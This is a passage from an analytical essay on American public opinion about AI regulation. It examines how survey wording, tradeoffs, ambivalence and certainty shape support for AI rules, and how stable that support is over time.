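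Support was lowest among people who said AI was "neither an opportunity nor a risk". After Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for other differences, this group scored 0.21 points below people who saw AI as an opportunity and 0.85 below those who saw it as a risk. That answer fits Tom, who is indifferent, better than Elena, who sees AI as both. Within the majority, indifferent people may therefore be weaker supporters than ambivalent people, though the question gave ambivalent people no good way to identify themselves.

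Fear of AI better predicted which regulation people chose. Those who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally, more strongly preferred safety to innovation. If people become less afraid of AI, they may still agree that it needs regulation but care less whether the rules protect them.

### When the question names a cost

Pollsters most often name slower progress as the drawback of AI rules, and it does little to reduce support. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of American adults in a Gallup survey wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI, even if that meant slower progress. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological competitiveness,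 which had no obvious reason to want that result.

This is weaker evidence for the safeguard explanation than it looks, because the 64% of Americans who already think AI is moving too fast would see slower development as an added benefit rather than a drawback. The question is also about maintaining rules, which may be easier to support than introducing new ones.

In its 2026 survey, described in *AI Governance*, the AI governance nonprofit Fathom first asked respondents to rate the importance of twenty principles for a good future with AI, and 90% called child safety very important. Fathom then restated each principle with a drawback, such as holding companies accountable "even if this creates liability risks for companies" or verifying AI systems "even if it slows innovation". Support barely changed, with 87% still calling accountability important and 86% saying the same of verification.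 Finally, Fathom had respondents choose between principles that could conflict.

Results were much closer when people had to choose between options. Respondents preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, to the United States keeping full control over its own AI by only 49% to 41%. They preferred sharing decisions about AI more widely to leaving them to companies by 53% to 35%. Even on child safety, Fathom found the public split between checking products before launch and releasing them sooner with continued monitoring. Yet 90% of the same respondents had said it was important to verify that AI products for children were safe before use, according to Axios.

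An "even if" question mentions a downside but still measures only whether people think the principle is important, while a question that offers a choice lets them pick something else they value. The split over child safety doesn't necessarily mean that parents stopped caring, since monitoring also seems to offer some protection. But testing before release is one of the main forms of safety regulation, and support for it looks far weaker when people can choose a faster alternative that also sounds safe.

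Support falls most clearly when a proposal means giving up national control. Axios reports that support for international cooperation in Fathom's survey fell from 47% to 34% when cooperation required the United States to cede control. The AI Policy Institute's poll asked about a milder proposal, coordinating with allies on standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. In the seven-country experiment, Americans showed no real preference between international and national rules.

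Fathom found that 83% of Americans would slow AGI development until people understand its risks better, one of the most popular positions in these surveys. But support split almost evenly when the question added international coordination to manage the slowdown. The United States cannot slow development in other countries by itself, so many of the 83% seem to want a slowdown without the most obvious means of achieving it. This fits the explanation that people readily support a policy when the question mentions no tradeoffs.

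Competition with China appears less important when people rate goals one at a time. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But respondents could call every goal important without having to give one up. Someone may also care little about a race with China and still object to foreign governments having a say over American AI.

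A policy can keep majority support even after people hear the case against it. The University of Maryland asked Americans about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents read arguments against the treaty, including that enemies could gain an advantage, and 60–64% found them convincing. More respondents, 74–81%, found the arguments in favour convincing, and in the end 74% supported the treaty.

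Those totals must overlap, so at least 34% of respondents found an argument against the treaty convincing and still backed it. They could see both sides of the regulation itself, not just of the technology, and still reach a decision. This favours the safeguard explanation, although weapons that kill without a human decision are an unusually alarming use of AI.

The evidence that support survives tradeoffs mostly concerns burdens on companies, innovation or the country, rather than on respondents themselves. A rise in the price of a chatbot subscription or in a respondent's own taxes would be a harder test. Axios notes that Fathom did attach higher costs for taxpayers to some principles, but the results Fathom highlights concern companies and innovation.

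### From general support to particular rules

If people say they support action on AI without having thought much about it, their support should shrink as proposals become more specific, because details give them something to object to. There is some sign of this in 2021 findings by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, who reported much stronger support for "careful management" of AI than for government regulation. Careful management could mean almost anything, including companies supervising themselves.

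The AI Policy Institute's results run the same way:

| Proposal | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 59% | 23% | 18% |

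The first two proposals describe an outcome that nearly everyone would like. The institute did not say how an off switch would work, and the researchers it cites discuss methods as different as controls on computer chips and cutting the power to data centres. The last three describe government actions, and more people oppose them or are unsure. They still have majorities of more than two to one, which is hard to explain if people are only endorsing a pleasant phrase. The question format may also explain some of the drop, since the first two were agree-or-disagree statements, which tend to attract extra agreement.

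Specific proposals can also be very popular. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 80% favoured banning political campaigns from using deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of real people) in their advertisements. The only obvious losers from such a ban are campaigns that want to deceive voters. Support seems to depend less on how specific a proposal is than on whether it visibly takes away something people want.

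Some published figures for specific policies also come from surveys about policies already known to be popular. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) covers surveys on AI and thirteen other topics, and reports that the organisers chose the questions because earlier surveys had found bipartisan support for them. High support for those policies therefore does not show how much support an ordinary bill would get.

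Support for stricter proposals depends heavily on the alternative. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems when the only alternative was no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory standards, support for the ban fell to 21%, and 66% chose the standards.

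At least 42% of voters therefore wanted the ban only when they could not have standards. These answers can be consistent, because a person who ranks standards first, a ban second and no rules last would give them. That ranking fits the safeguard explanation, since standards keep the technology and limit its dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Because many voters prefer standards to a ban, however, a poll showing two-thirds support for a pause is weak evidence that two-thirds would defend a pause against a moderate bill.

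### Whom people would trust to regulate

People can want AI regulated without trusting anyone to write the rules. Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, then a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the listed bodies.

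Fathom also found that independent experts were the most trusted, at 71%, but technology companies came second at 61%, ahead of federal agencies at 51% and elected officials at 37%. Asking people to pick three favourites gives lower figures than asking them to judge each body separately, and many of Fathom's respondents were regular AI users, who may think better of the companies. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* describes independent bodies that check AI systems as a key part of Fathom's plans for governing AI, so Fathom has a stake in the experts' lead. Navigator's similar finding makes it less likely that Fathom's questions produced that lead.

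People can trust companies more than agencies and still not want companies in charge. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Half would let American states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% would bar them from regulating it. In the seven-country experiment, the preference for government over firms was much weaker, and respondents in Brazil slightly preferred firms.

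Low trust in politicians lets opponents of a bill agree that AI needs rules but argue that this agency, or this Congress, will get them wrong. Labow reports that 39% of Americans trust neither major party to handle AI well. Independent experts are more popular, but they cannot fine a company or stop it from releasing a model unless elected officials give them the power.

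## Whether answers stay the same over time

People often change their answers to survey questions, but the overall results usually change slowly. In a panel of Florida voters, a quarter changed their answer about abortion within a few months, yet the overall result hardly changed. American opinion about AI has also been steady in most years, with a few large shifts. Hardly any surveys have tracked the same people's views on AI regulation over time, but a rough estimate from a 2026 survey suggests that about four-fifths of those who thought in the spring that the government was doing too little still thought so in the summer.

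### Random answers or mixed reasons

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same Americans' answers to policy questions in interviews about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone answered at random. Converse estimated from congressional votes that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

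Converse concluded, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) summarise it, that many people had no meaningful attitude on these issues but politely chose one of the answers on offer, almost at random. The 13 in 20 would fit a public in which 30% have firm opinions and 70% toss a coin, since all of the first group and half of the second would repeat their answer (30% + 35% = 65%).

Answers about party loyalty were by far the most stable, and views on school desegregation and guaranteed jobs held up better than views on foreign aid. The least stable answers concerned the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and utilities. Converse thought that most people had never considered this question before the interview, and that its wording did not make clear who would gain. Many questions about AI regulation have the same weakness, since they concern how far the government should control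 private companies in a technical field and rarely mention who would win or lose.

Zaller and Feldman offered another explanation for the unstable answers. Most people have several reasons or feelings that incline them one way or the other on an issue, and these often conflict. When an interviewer calls, people answer from the few that come to mind, which may depend on a recent conversation or news story. The evidence came from interviews in 1987 in which people described what they were thinking about as they answered, and did so again about a month later.

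Suppose a woman has ten considerations about AI regulation, six for it and four against. In each interview, three of them come to mind at random, and she answers with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 20 have all three in favour and 60 have two in favour, so she says yes two times in three. The chance that she says yes in two separate interviews is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and the chance that she says no in both is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. She therefore gives the same answer both times in only 5/9 of cases, or 56%.

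| Considerations for and against | Says yes | Same answer in two interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 and 4 | 67% | 56% |
| 7 and 3 | 82% | 70% |
| 8 and 2 | 93% | 88% |
| 9 and 1 | 100% | 100% |

Someone with nine considerations for regulation and one against never changes her answer, because two considerations against it can never come to mind together. Thinking more also makes answers more stable. If the woman with the 6–4 split called nine of her ten considerations to mind, at least five would favour regulation, so she would always say yes. In this model, mixed opinions produce unstable answers only when people answer off the top of their heads.

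The two explanations are hard to tell apart. A public made up of people with 6–4 and 7–3 splits would also repeat its answers about 13 times in 20. Converse ran a further test using a third interview. If people who changed sides between the first and second interviews were answering at random, their second answer should not help to predict their third. That was almost exactly true of the question on housing and utilities, and roughly true of the others. But Zaller and Feldman's explanation leads to the same prediction. Someone who leans towards yes is just as likely to answer yes and then no as no and then yes, so we can't tell which way she leans from the direction of the change.

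Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal for AI regulation. If 30% of the public firmly favoured more regulation and the other 70% answered by coin toss, 65% would say yes, very close to the 66% that Navigator Research found in October 2026, but only the 30% would hold that opinion. If everyone had a 6–4 split in favour, 67% would say yes and the whole public would lean towards regulation, though not very firmly.

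The larger the majority, the fewer respondents can have answered at random. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. At most 28% could have chosen by tossing a fair coin, because half of them would have been among the 14% who did not choose support. But some people agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, and the 28% limit does not apply to them.

In a later reassessment, Zaller judged that the model of people sampling their considerations "remains sound". But he conceded that the book that developed the model had understated the force of opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape and people may struggle to express in a survey.

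### Settled preferences and poor questions

People may also have settled preferences that survey questions measure badly. The phrase "more regulation" could make someone think of child safety one day and paperwork for small firms the next. Their answer would change even though their views on both had stayed the same.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking several questions about each issue and separating what the answers have in common from the quirks of each question. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* did this with panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, and found surprisingly stable preferences in many policy areas. Other political scientists doubt that poor measurement is the main reason answers change, and estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

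Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. A preference inferred from several answers will nearly always look steadier than any one of those answers. Most polls on AI regulation include one general question about it, so people's answers will probably vary more than their underlying preferences. This is reassuring only if people have such preferences, which asking one question repeatedly cannot establish.

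### Whether ambivalent people change their answers more

If people do sample from their considerations, those with more mixed considerations should change their answers more often. Psychologists have tested this prediction with inconsistent results. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) lists two earlier studies that linked ambivalence to less stable attitudes and three that did not.

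Armitage and Conner (2000) found no link between ambivalence and how stable attitudes are over time, but Craig, Martinez and Kane (2005) did. Two German studies measured attitudes to everyday activities, such as eating fast food and watching television, twice, 14 days apart. More ambivalent attitudes were less stable for only a minority of the activities. When the researchers combined all the results, they found a weak but reliable link.

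Luttrell and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on how certain people were of their attitudes. To test this, they used an existing telephone survey of Florida voters picked at random from the electoral rolls. Interviewers reached 708 people in January and February 1999 and 60% of them again in June. The respondents' average age was 60.

Both interviews included the question "would you describe yourself as pro-choice or pro-life?" People could also answer that they were neutral or did not know. In the first interview, they also rated their agreement with "I sometimes have mixed feelings and beliefs about the abortion issue", which measured ambivalence, and "I think my views about abortion are absolutely correct", which measured certainty.

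Of the 418 people who answered the abortion question twice, 314 gave the same answer and 104, or 25%, gave a different one. Only 41 switched sides. The other 63 moved to or from a neutral answer or "don't know".

Ambivalence made the most difference among people who were sure they were right. For the most certain voters, each extra point on a five-point scale of agreement with the "mixed feelings" statement raised the odds of a changed answer by about 54%. At that rate, if 10% of certain voters without mixed feelings changed their answer, about 38% of equally certain voters with very mixed feelings would too. Among voters who were much less certain, ambivalence made no detectable difference.

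Voters who were more certain gave more stable answers only if their feelings were not very mixed. For voters with few mixed feelings, each extra point of certainty cut the odds of a changed answer by about 31%. Among those with very mixed feelings, greater certainty was linked to more change, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance. In three earlier studies of students' attitudes to organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, the same researchers had found that certainty clearly made very mixed attitudes less stable.

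Luttrell and colleagues attribute this to people trusting their own reactions. People who are certain rely on whatever comes to mind, which for an ambivalent person may be favourable one month and unfavourable the next. They may also be keener to resolve their mixed feelings, and so look for information that settles the matter. Either way, a pollster should not take an ambivalent person's confidence as a sign that their answer will last. Elena, the nurse who is quite sure that AI is both good and bad, could change her overall verdict more easily than her confidence suggests.

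This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since a study whose participants were mostly unsure of themselves would find little effect of ambivalence. But the Florida result comes from one question on one subject, and the survey cannot show whether people changed their minds or just answered differently. It may also overlap with the 2005 finding, because Kane ran the Florida survey and was one of the three researchers behind the earlier finding. Abortion is a demanding test because most people have settled views on it, so ambivalence might matter more for a newer subject such as AI.

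In Florida, people who felt torn were also more likely to change their answers, but this link did not depend on how certain they were. To learn whose opinion about AI is likely to shift, a pollster should therefore ask people both how mixed their views are and how sure they are of them. Asking only whether they feel conflicted would miss people who are comfortable with their mixed views.

None of these studies concerned AI regulation, and a person who is torn about AI may not be torn about the rules. If Elena had a 5–5 split on AI but a 9–1 split on the rules, her opinion of AI would shift often while her support for the rules would rarely change.

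### How changeable people produce steady totals

Suppose 1,000 people each have six considerations for regulation and four against. In the first interview, about 667 say yes. In the second, a third of those 667 (222 people) say no, and two-thirds of the 333 who first said no (also 222 people) say yes. So 444 people have changed their answers, but the number saying yes is still 667. In practice, chance would typically move the share saying yes by a percentage point or two.

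The Florida voters showed much the same pattern on a smaller scale. Between the two interviews, 41 people left the pro-choice group and 37 joined it, so it shrank from 222 to 218. The pro-life group went from 155 to 153. *Public Opinion, Attitude Stability, and Education Policy* describes the same contrast in research on American politics, where opinion on major issues looks remarkably steady in large surveys but individuals' answers may not be.

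The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found that overall public opinion on policy is often steady. They collected 1,128 American survey questions on policy that pollsters had asked at least twice, weeks to years apart. On 58% of them, opinion never moved by six percentage points or more, their threshold for a real change.

The six-point threshold makes opinion look somewhat steadier than it is. Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objects that Page and Shapiro ignored the actual sample sizes, and that smaller changes can be statistically significant. Answers to the other 42% of questions changed by six points or more. A pollster who repeats a question about AI regulation should expect a similar result, but a large change would not be very unusual.

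Individual changes cancel out only if different people think of different things, so they stop cancelling out when a news story brings the same consideration to everyone's mind. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident, and for a few weeks one argument for regulation is always among the three considerations that come to mind. The other two still come at random from the remaining nine. In the public where everyone has a 6–4 split, 83% would now say yes. If the news instead reminded everyone of an argument against regulation, such as that the rules had delayed a new medicine, only 42% would say yes.

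| Considerations for and against | Say yes in a quiet month | When everyone thinks of an argument for | When everyone thinks of an argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 67% | 83% | 42% |
| 7 and 3 | 82% | 92% | 58% |
| 8 and 2 | 93% | 97% | 78% |
| 9 and 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nobody in this example learns anything new. Total support changes because the story shifts everyone's attention, and it returns to its earlier level when the story fades. Steady polls from months with little news coverage therefore show little about how support would hold up during heavy coverage. The table also suggests that a majority can shrink more than it can grow, because most of its members' considerations already favour regulation and one more reminder adds little.

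An event that gives people a new consideration has a smaller but more lasting effect than one that only draws temporary attention. If everyone with a 6–4 split permanently gained a seventh reason for regulation, 72% would say yes even after the story left the news. Polls should therefore show a brief spike when an event draws temporary attention and a lasting shift when it adds a new consideration. Real events probably do some of both.

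Errors that push everyone's answers the same way do not cancel out. If a question's wording makes "yes" sound more responsible, a larger sample will not remove the bias. Comparing answers between years is safer if the wording stays the same, because the bias should be about equal each time.

### How American opinion about AI has moved

Our World in Data lists two YouGov series among the few sources that track opinion about AI over time. One covers job automation, and the other covers whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) has the most useful series on feelings about AI in general.

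| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the more concerned group grew by 14 points. The other years differ by no more than two points, which is about what chance produces even in large samples. The 2026 survey alone had a margin of error of 1.8 points.

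The jump in concern appears to be lasting. Concern has stayed at its new level for three more surveys, as we would expect if many people had acquired a lasting new reason to worry. A change in survey method does not explain the jump, because Pew Research Center ran these surveys entirely online until June 2024. It has since interviewed some people by telephone, with no visible effect on the results.

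The mixed group accounted for most of the net change, shrinking by 10 points while the more excited group shrank by five. This fits the idea that ambivalent people are easier to sway. But the totals do not show which people changed their answers, what they changed them to, or whether they had strong feelings on both sides, like Elena, or weak ones, like Tom.

In Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, by contrast, the share of Americans who believed AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Most of the others said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, the answer 52% gave in 2026.

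Americans' views of AI became more favourable in surveys up to 2025, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared within a year. Young adults' views changed most. In 2026, 47% of those aged 18 to 29 saw more harm than good in AI, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. They were already turning against AI between 2024 and 2025, while the public as a whole was still becoming more favourable.

Some measures did not return to their old levels. The share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, but Gallup notes that this was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose to 79%, slightly above any earlier result. Views of AI's harm, the companies that use it and its effect on jobs can evidently change independently.

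Pew's and Gallup's results differ in both periods. From 2023 to 2025, Pew's figures were flat while Gallup's improved by nine points. In the following year, Pew's "more concerned" group grew by only two points while Gallup's harm figure rose by eight. Differences between the questions probably explain much of this. Gallup asks people to judge AI's effects, while Pew asks how its increased use in daily life makes them feel. Someone who found a chatbot helpful in 2024 might have stopped thinking that AI did more harm than good, yet remained uneasy about how quickly it was spreading. A later bad experience could have reversed that judgment while leaving them just as uneasy as before.

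A question with only three possible answers records a shift in opinion only when people switch answers, so the size of the middle group matters as well. More than half the public has chosen Gallup's middle answer, leaving many who can still move to the negative one. In Pew's survey, a majority or very nearly one has chosen the negative answer since 2023, and those people could become much more worried without changing their answer.

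Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports on a survey question with no middle answer. Respondents could say that AI had "tremendous potential" to improve their lives, that it presented significant risks to their quality of life, or that they were not sure. The share choosing potential fell from about 52% to 43%, the share choosing risks rose from about 33% to 49%, and the share answering "not sure" fell from about 16% to 9%. The drop in "not sure" answers equals nearly half of the rise in the share choosing risks, so that part of the rise may come from people who formed an opinion for the first time.

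The speed of this change is unclear, because Research!America dates the first survey to 2020 in one place and to August 2023 in another. Pew's series moved in the same direction over the whole period, and Gallup's did from 2025 to 2026. As with other forced-choice questions, though, many people who picked the risk statement may have had mixed feelings.

### Whether support for regulation has changed

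Polling series on regulation are much shorter than those on feelings about AI. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. If it interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the rise only just meets Page and Shapiro's threshold, and two polls are not enough to tell whether it is lasting or temporary.

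The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys, the first in February and March and the second in June and July. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of two points to a rise of seven, so the result is compatible with both no change and the six-point rise that Navigator found. Navigator's surveys were ten months apart and continued into the autumn, so much of its increase could have come after Annenberg finished.

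The same people changed their views quickly on a related subject. In the first Annenberg survey, 49% opposed the construction in their area of new data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In the second, four months later, 61% did. Because the survey could detect a shift this large, the small change in views on regulation is stronger evidence that those views were steady.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys are especially valuable because 1,241 people, 93% of the original sample, took part in both. The center reports the correlation between people's first and second answers, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The correlation was .64 for AI's expected impact on the country and .55 for local data centers.

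These figures indicate moderate stability. The correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was .66, though their habits may really have changed in four months. The .64 slightly overstates stability because it leaves out 152 panel members, apparently because they were unsure in one survey or the other. People without a clear opinion are probably among the most likely to give a different answer next time.

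Annenberg does not report a correlation for the regulation question, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of how many people changed their answers. Among those interviewed twice, the share who said "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 7.1. The more people changed their answers, the wider that interval would be. If weighting, the adjustment that makes a sample resemble the population, widened this interval by as much as it widened the others in the survey, then about 27% of people moved into or out of the "too little" group.

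Given the net rise of 3.4 points, that means about 15% joined the group and 12% left it. Roughly 54% of all respondents would have said "too little" both times, or about four-fifths of those who had said so in the spring. The totals alone show only that at least 33% did. The estimate is sensitive to the assumption about weighting. If weighting mattered less than assumed, more people must have changed their answers.

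On this estimate, 73% of people stayed on the same side. Only about 56% would have done so if everyone had a 6–4 split, or had answered at random in the same proportions. Americans' views on regulating AI are therefore firmer than either assumption implies, but they still appear less settled than views on abortion. Over a similar interval, 19% of the Florida voters moved into or out of the pro-choice group, compared with the estimated 27% who changed sides here.

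The estimate is based on one very general question, asked in the spring and summer of one year. It cannot show how many of the people who stopped saying "too little" had come to oppose regulation, but few can have, because only 8% said in either survey that the government had done too much. Most must have moved to "about the right amount", which 26% chose in the spring and 22% in the summer. That is a modest change of opinion and may be easy to reverse.

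### Other panels on AI

The most promising source of individual-level data is a study by researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany, who surveyed Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025. IWM's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* (2026) describes the study, which covers how people use AI, what they know about it and what they think of it. The researchers measured general attitudes to AI and its perceived risks and opportunities in all six waves, but none of the published measures appears to concern government regulation. Several of the analyses are still in progress.

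The sample would also be a poor guide to public support for regulation. IWM's *AI Trends_Wave6*, the questionnaire for the final wave, screens out anyone who neither uses AI systems nor is open to using them soon. This excludes people who want nothing to do with AI, who may have firm views on restricting it.

The Tübingen data contain one hint that opinions may have become slightly less mixed over the year. The general attitude scale has twelve statements, some favourable, such as "AI will make this world a better place", and some unfavourable, such as "I am afraid of AI". According to IWM's *Database API Reference* (2025), the consistency of people's answers across these statements rose from .92 in the first wave to .95 in the last, where 1 is perfect consistency. But answering the same statements six times could also have made people more consistent, and those with less settled views may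 have dropped out.

*Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) tracked attitudes among 8,806 respondents in six European countries over three waves. People who generally trusted political institutions, especially the European Union, were more positive about AI and less negative. The study covers political trust and attitudes toward AI, so it does not show whether the same people kept supporting regulation.

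A much smaller panel suggests that positive and negative attitudes to AI can weaken together, a change that ordinary polls would miss. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on 114 people who rated their positive and negative attitudes separately, three times in just over a year. Between the first and last surveys, the average positive rating fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and the average negative rating from 3.45 to 3.17. Over the same period, they reported becoming more dependent on AI.

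Both ratings fell, so the gap between them hardly changed, and a question about whether people were more excited or more concerned might have detected no change. But the group had become less like Elena and a little more like Tom. With only 114 people, the result is weak evidence about the wider public. If the same shift happened more widely, the share of people answering "equally concerned and excited" could stay the same while some of them moved from ambivalence to indifference. In the seven-country experiment, people who saw AI as neither an opportunity nor a risk were the least supportive of regulating it.

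## Whether arguments and framing change ambivalent minds

In several experiments, messages changed ambivalent people's answers more than the answers of people with one-sided attitudes. In others, ambivalence made no difference, or ambivalent people changed their answer to one question while their related views stayed much the same. The main experiments on messages about AI did not test ambivalent people separately, but they show that a single article can substantially change what people think of AI while hardly changing their support for regulating it. Opponents of regulation would need a far larger effect to overturn the majority that Navigator Research found in October 2026.

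### Why a mixed attitude might give way

Suppose Elena, the nurse who sees both good and bad in AI, reads that safety rules will delay the software that finds tumours. She already values that software, so the argument can sway her without changing her beliefs about AI if she gives that benefit more weight or thinks of it first when a pollster calls. A person who saw nothing good in AI would first have to accept that the software works.

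The discomfort of feeling torn may also make her read more carefully. In a 1996 study of messages about immigrant groups, which Cavazza and colleagues summarise, Gregory Maio, David Bell and Victoria Esses found that ambivalent people examined the arguments more closely than others did. The researchers suggested that ambivalent people do this in the hope of settling the conflict. Ambivalent people were more persuaded than others by strong arguments, but not by weak ones.

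Closer reading cannot be the whole explanation. In another study that Cavazza and colleagues describe, an anti-drug message shown to more than 300 American adolescents had more effect on those who were ambivalent about marijuana, even though they had examined it no more closely than the rest. Ambivalent people may also choose which messages to examine. Clark, Wegener and Fabrigar found in 2008 that ambivalent people studied messages they expected to agree with and avoided thinking hard about those they expected to oppose. If Elena leans towards regulation, she may read an argument for it carefully and skim an attack on it.

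There is also reason to expect ambivalent people to be harder to persuade, because they know something of both sides and may have already considered the arguments for each.

### Diets, welfare and a presidential candidate

In a pair of experiments published in 2000, Armitage and Conner tested whether ambivalent people are easier to persuade. They found that a message in favour of low-fat diets persuaded hospital workers with mixed attitudes to such diets more than it persuaded those with less mixed attitudes, according to *Attitudinal Ambivalence and Openness to Persuasion* (Zemborain and Johar, 2007). They found no link between ambivalence and stability over time, so an ambivalent attitude can apparently change in response to an argument yet remain stable when nobody argues against it. But John Bassili found in 1996 that ambivalent people were no more vulnerable to opposing arguments than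 anyone else.

Ambivalent people may also pay more attention to what others think. In *The role of attitudinal ambivalence in susceptibility to consensus information*, Hodson, Maio and Esses (2001) showed participants a videotaped debate about social welfare, then gave them made-up information about which debater their fellow participants had supported. Participants who had started out ambivalent about welfare moved towards the supposed majority, whichever side it took, while those with less mixed attitudes moved away from it. Only one of nine other properties of attitudes produced a similar pattern, and that pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for ambivalence.

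If the same happens with AI, news that two-thirds of the public want more regulation would help keep ambivalent people supporting it. A decline in support would also be more dangerous, because reports of it could lead more of them to stop supporting regulation.

Zemborain and Johar found that ambivalent people were less selective about whom they believed. Just before the Democratic presidential primaries, they asked 77 Columbia University students about Dennis Kucinich, a candidate few of them knew much about. The students imagined hearing him either praised or criticized, by a friend or on the radio, and then rated him from −3 to +3. The researchers expected the students to treat the radio as more authoritative than the friend.

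| Students' attitudes | Source | Rating after praise | Rating after criticism | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More ambivalent | Friend | 1.08 | −1.56 | 2.64 |
| More ambivalent | Radio | 1.21 | −0.88 | 2.09 |
| Less ambivalent | Friend | 0.38 | 0.63 | −0.25 |
| Less ambivalent | Radio | 0.28 | −0.88 | 1.16 |

Less ambivalent students responded to the radio and ignored the friend, while more ambivalent students responded strongly to both. Since the researchers only measured ambivalence here, some other difference between the students could explain the result. In a later experiment, they varied ambivalence by giving 122 students either wholly positive or mixed information about an invented shower gel. The students then read a critical review by someone at their own university or at a small Midwestern one.

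Among students with mixed information, ratings on a seven-point scale fell by 1.25 after the review from their own university and by 1.11 after the other review. Among students with positive information, they fell by 1.63 and 0.13. So one-sided students changed at least as much as ambivalent ones when the source seemed reliable but, unlike ambivalent students, they discounted the less reliable source. This difference disappeared when they had to keep a seven-digit number in mind while reading.

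This suggests that an advertisement from a company with an obvious stake in AI regulation could influence an ambivalent voter about as much as a statement from an independent expert. Zemborain and Johar expect the effect only among people who know little about a subject and are still forming an impression of it. That describes many people's views of AI law better than their views of AI itself, because most of them have already heard a lot about AI.

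### Why being sure can make things worse

In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker argue that certainty amplifies whatever tendency an attitude already has. People who are sure of an attitude usually defend it better, and certainty should make a one-sided attitude more resistant to persuasion if it already tends to resist. But if a mixed attitude tends to yield, certainty should make it yield more.

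Tormala and Clarkson (2009) tested this idea in *An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty*. Participants read either consistent or conflicting information about a person, from a source with high or low credibility. The credible source made them surer of the opinion they formed. Later they read a persuasive message about the same person. Those with one-sided opinions changed more if they were unsure, and those with mixed opinions changed more if they were sure. A second experiment, about a new department store, had the same result.

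These opinions were only minutes old and concerned things that hardly mattered to the participants. But the results fit what Luttrell and colleagues found among Florida voters, where mixed feelings about abortion were linked to changed answers mainly when voters were sure they were right. As people use AI more, many may become surer that it is both useful and dangerous. On this evidence, that confidence would not make them harder to persuade with a good argument from either side.

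### Changing the answer without changing the attitude

When an ambivalent person moves towards a message, the change may be superficial. In *Bending without breaking*, Cavazza and Butera (2007) told Italian students that most students on their course rejected any link between traffic restrictions and lower pollution. They then asked again about traffic restrictions, and also about a related idea the message had not mentioned, banning diesel fuel because it pollutes. They analysed 131 students who had initially believed in the link.

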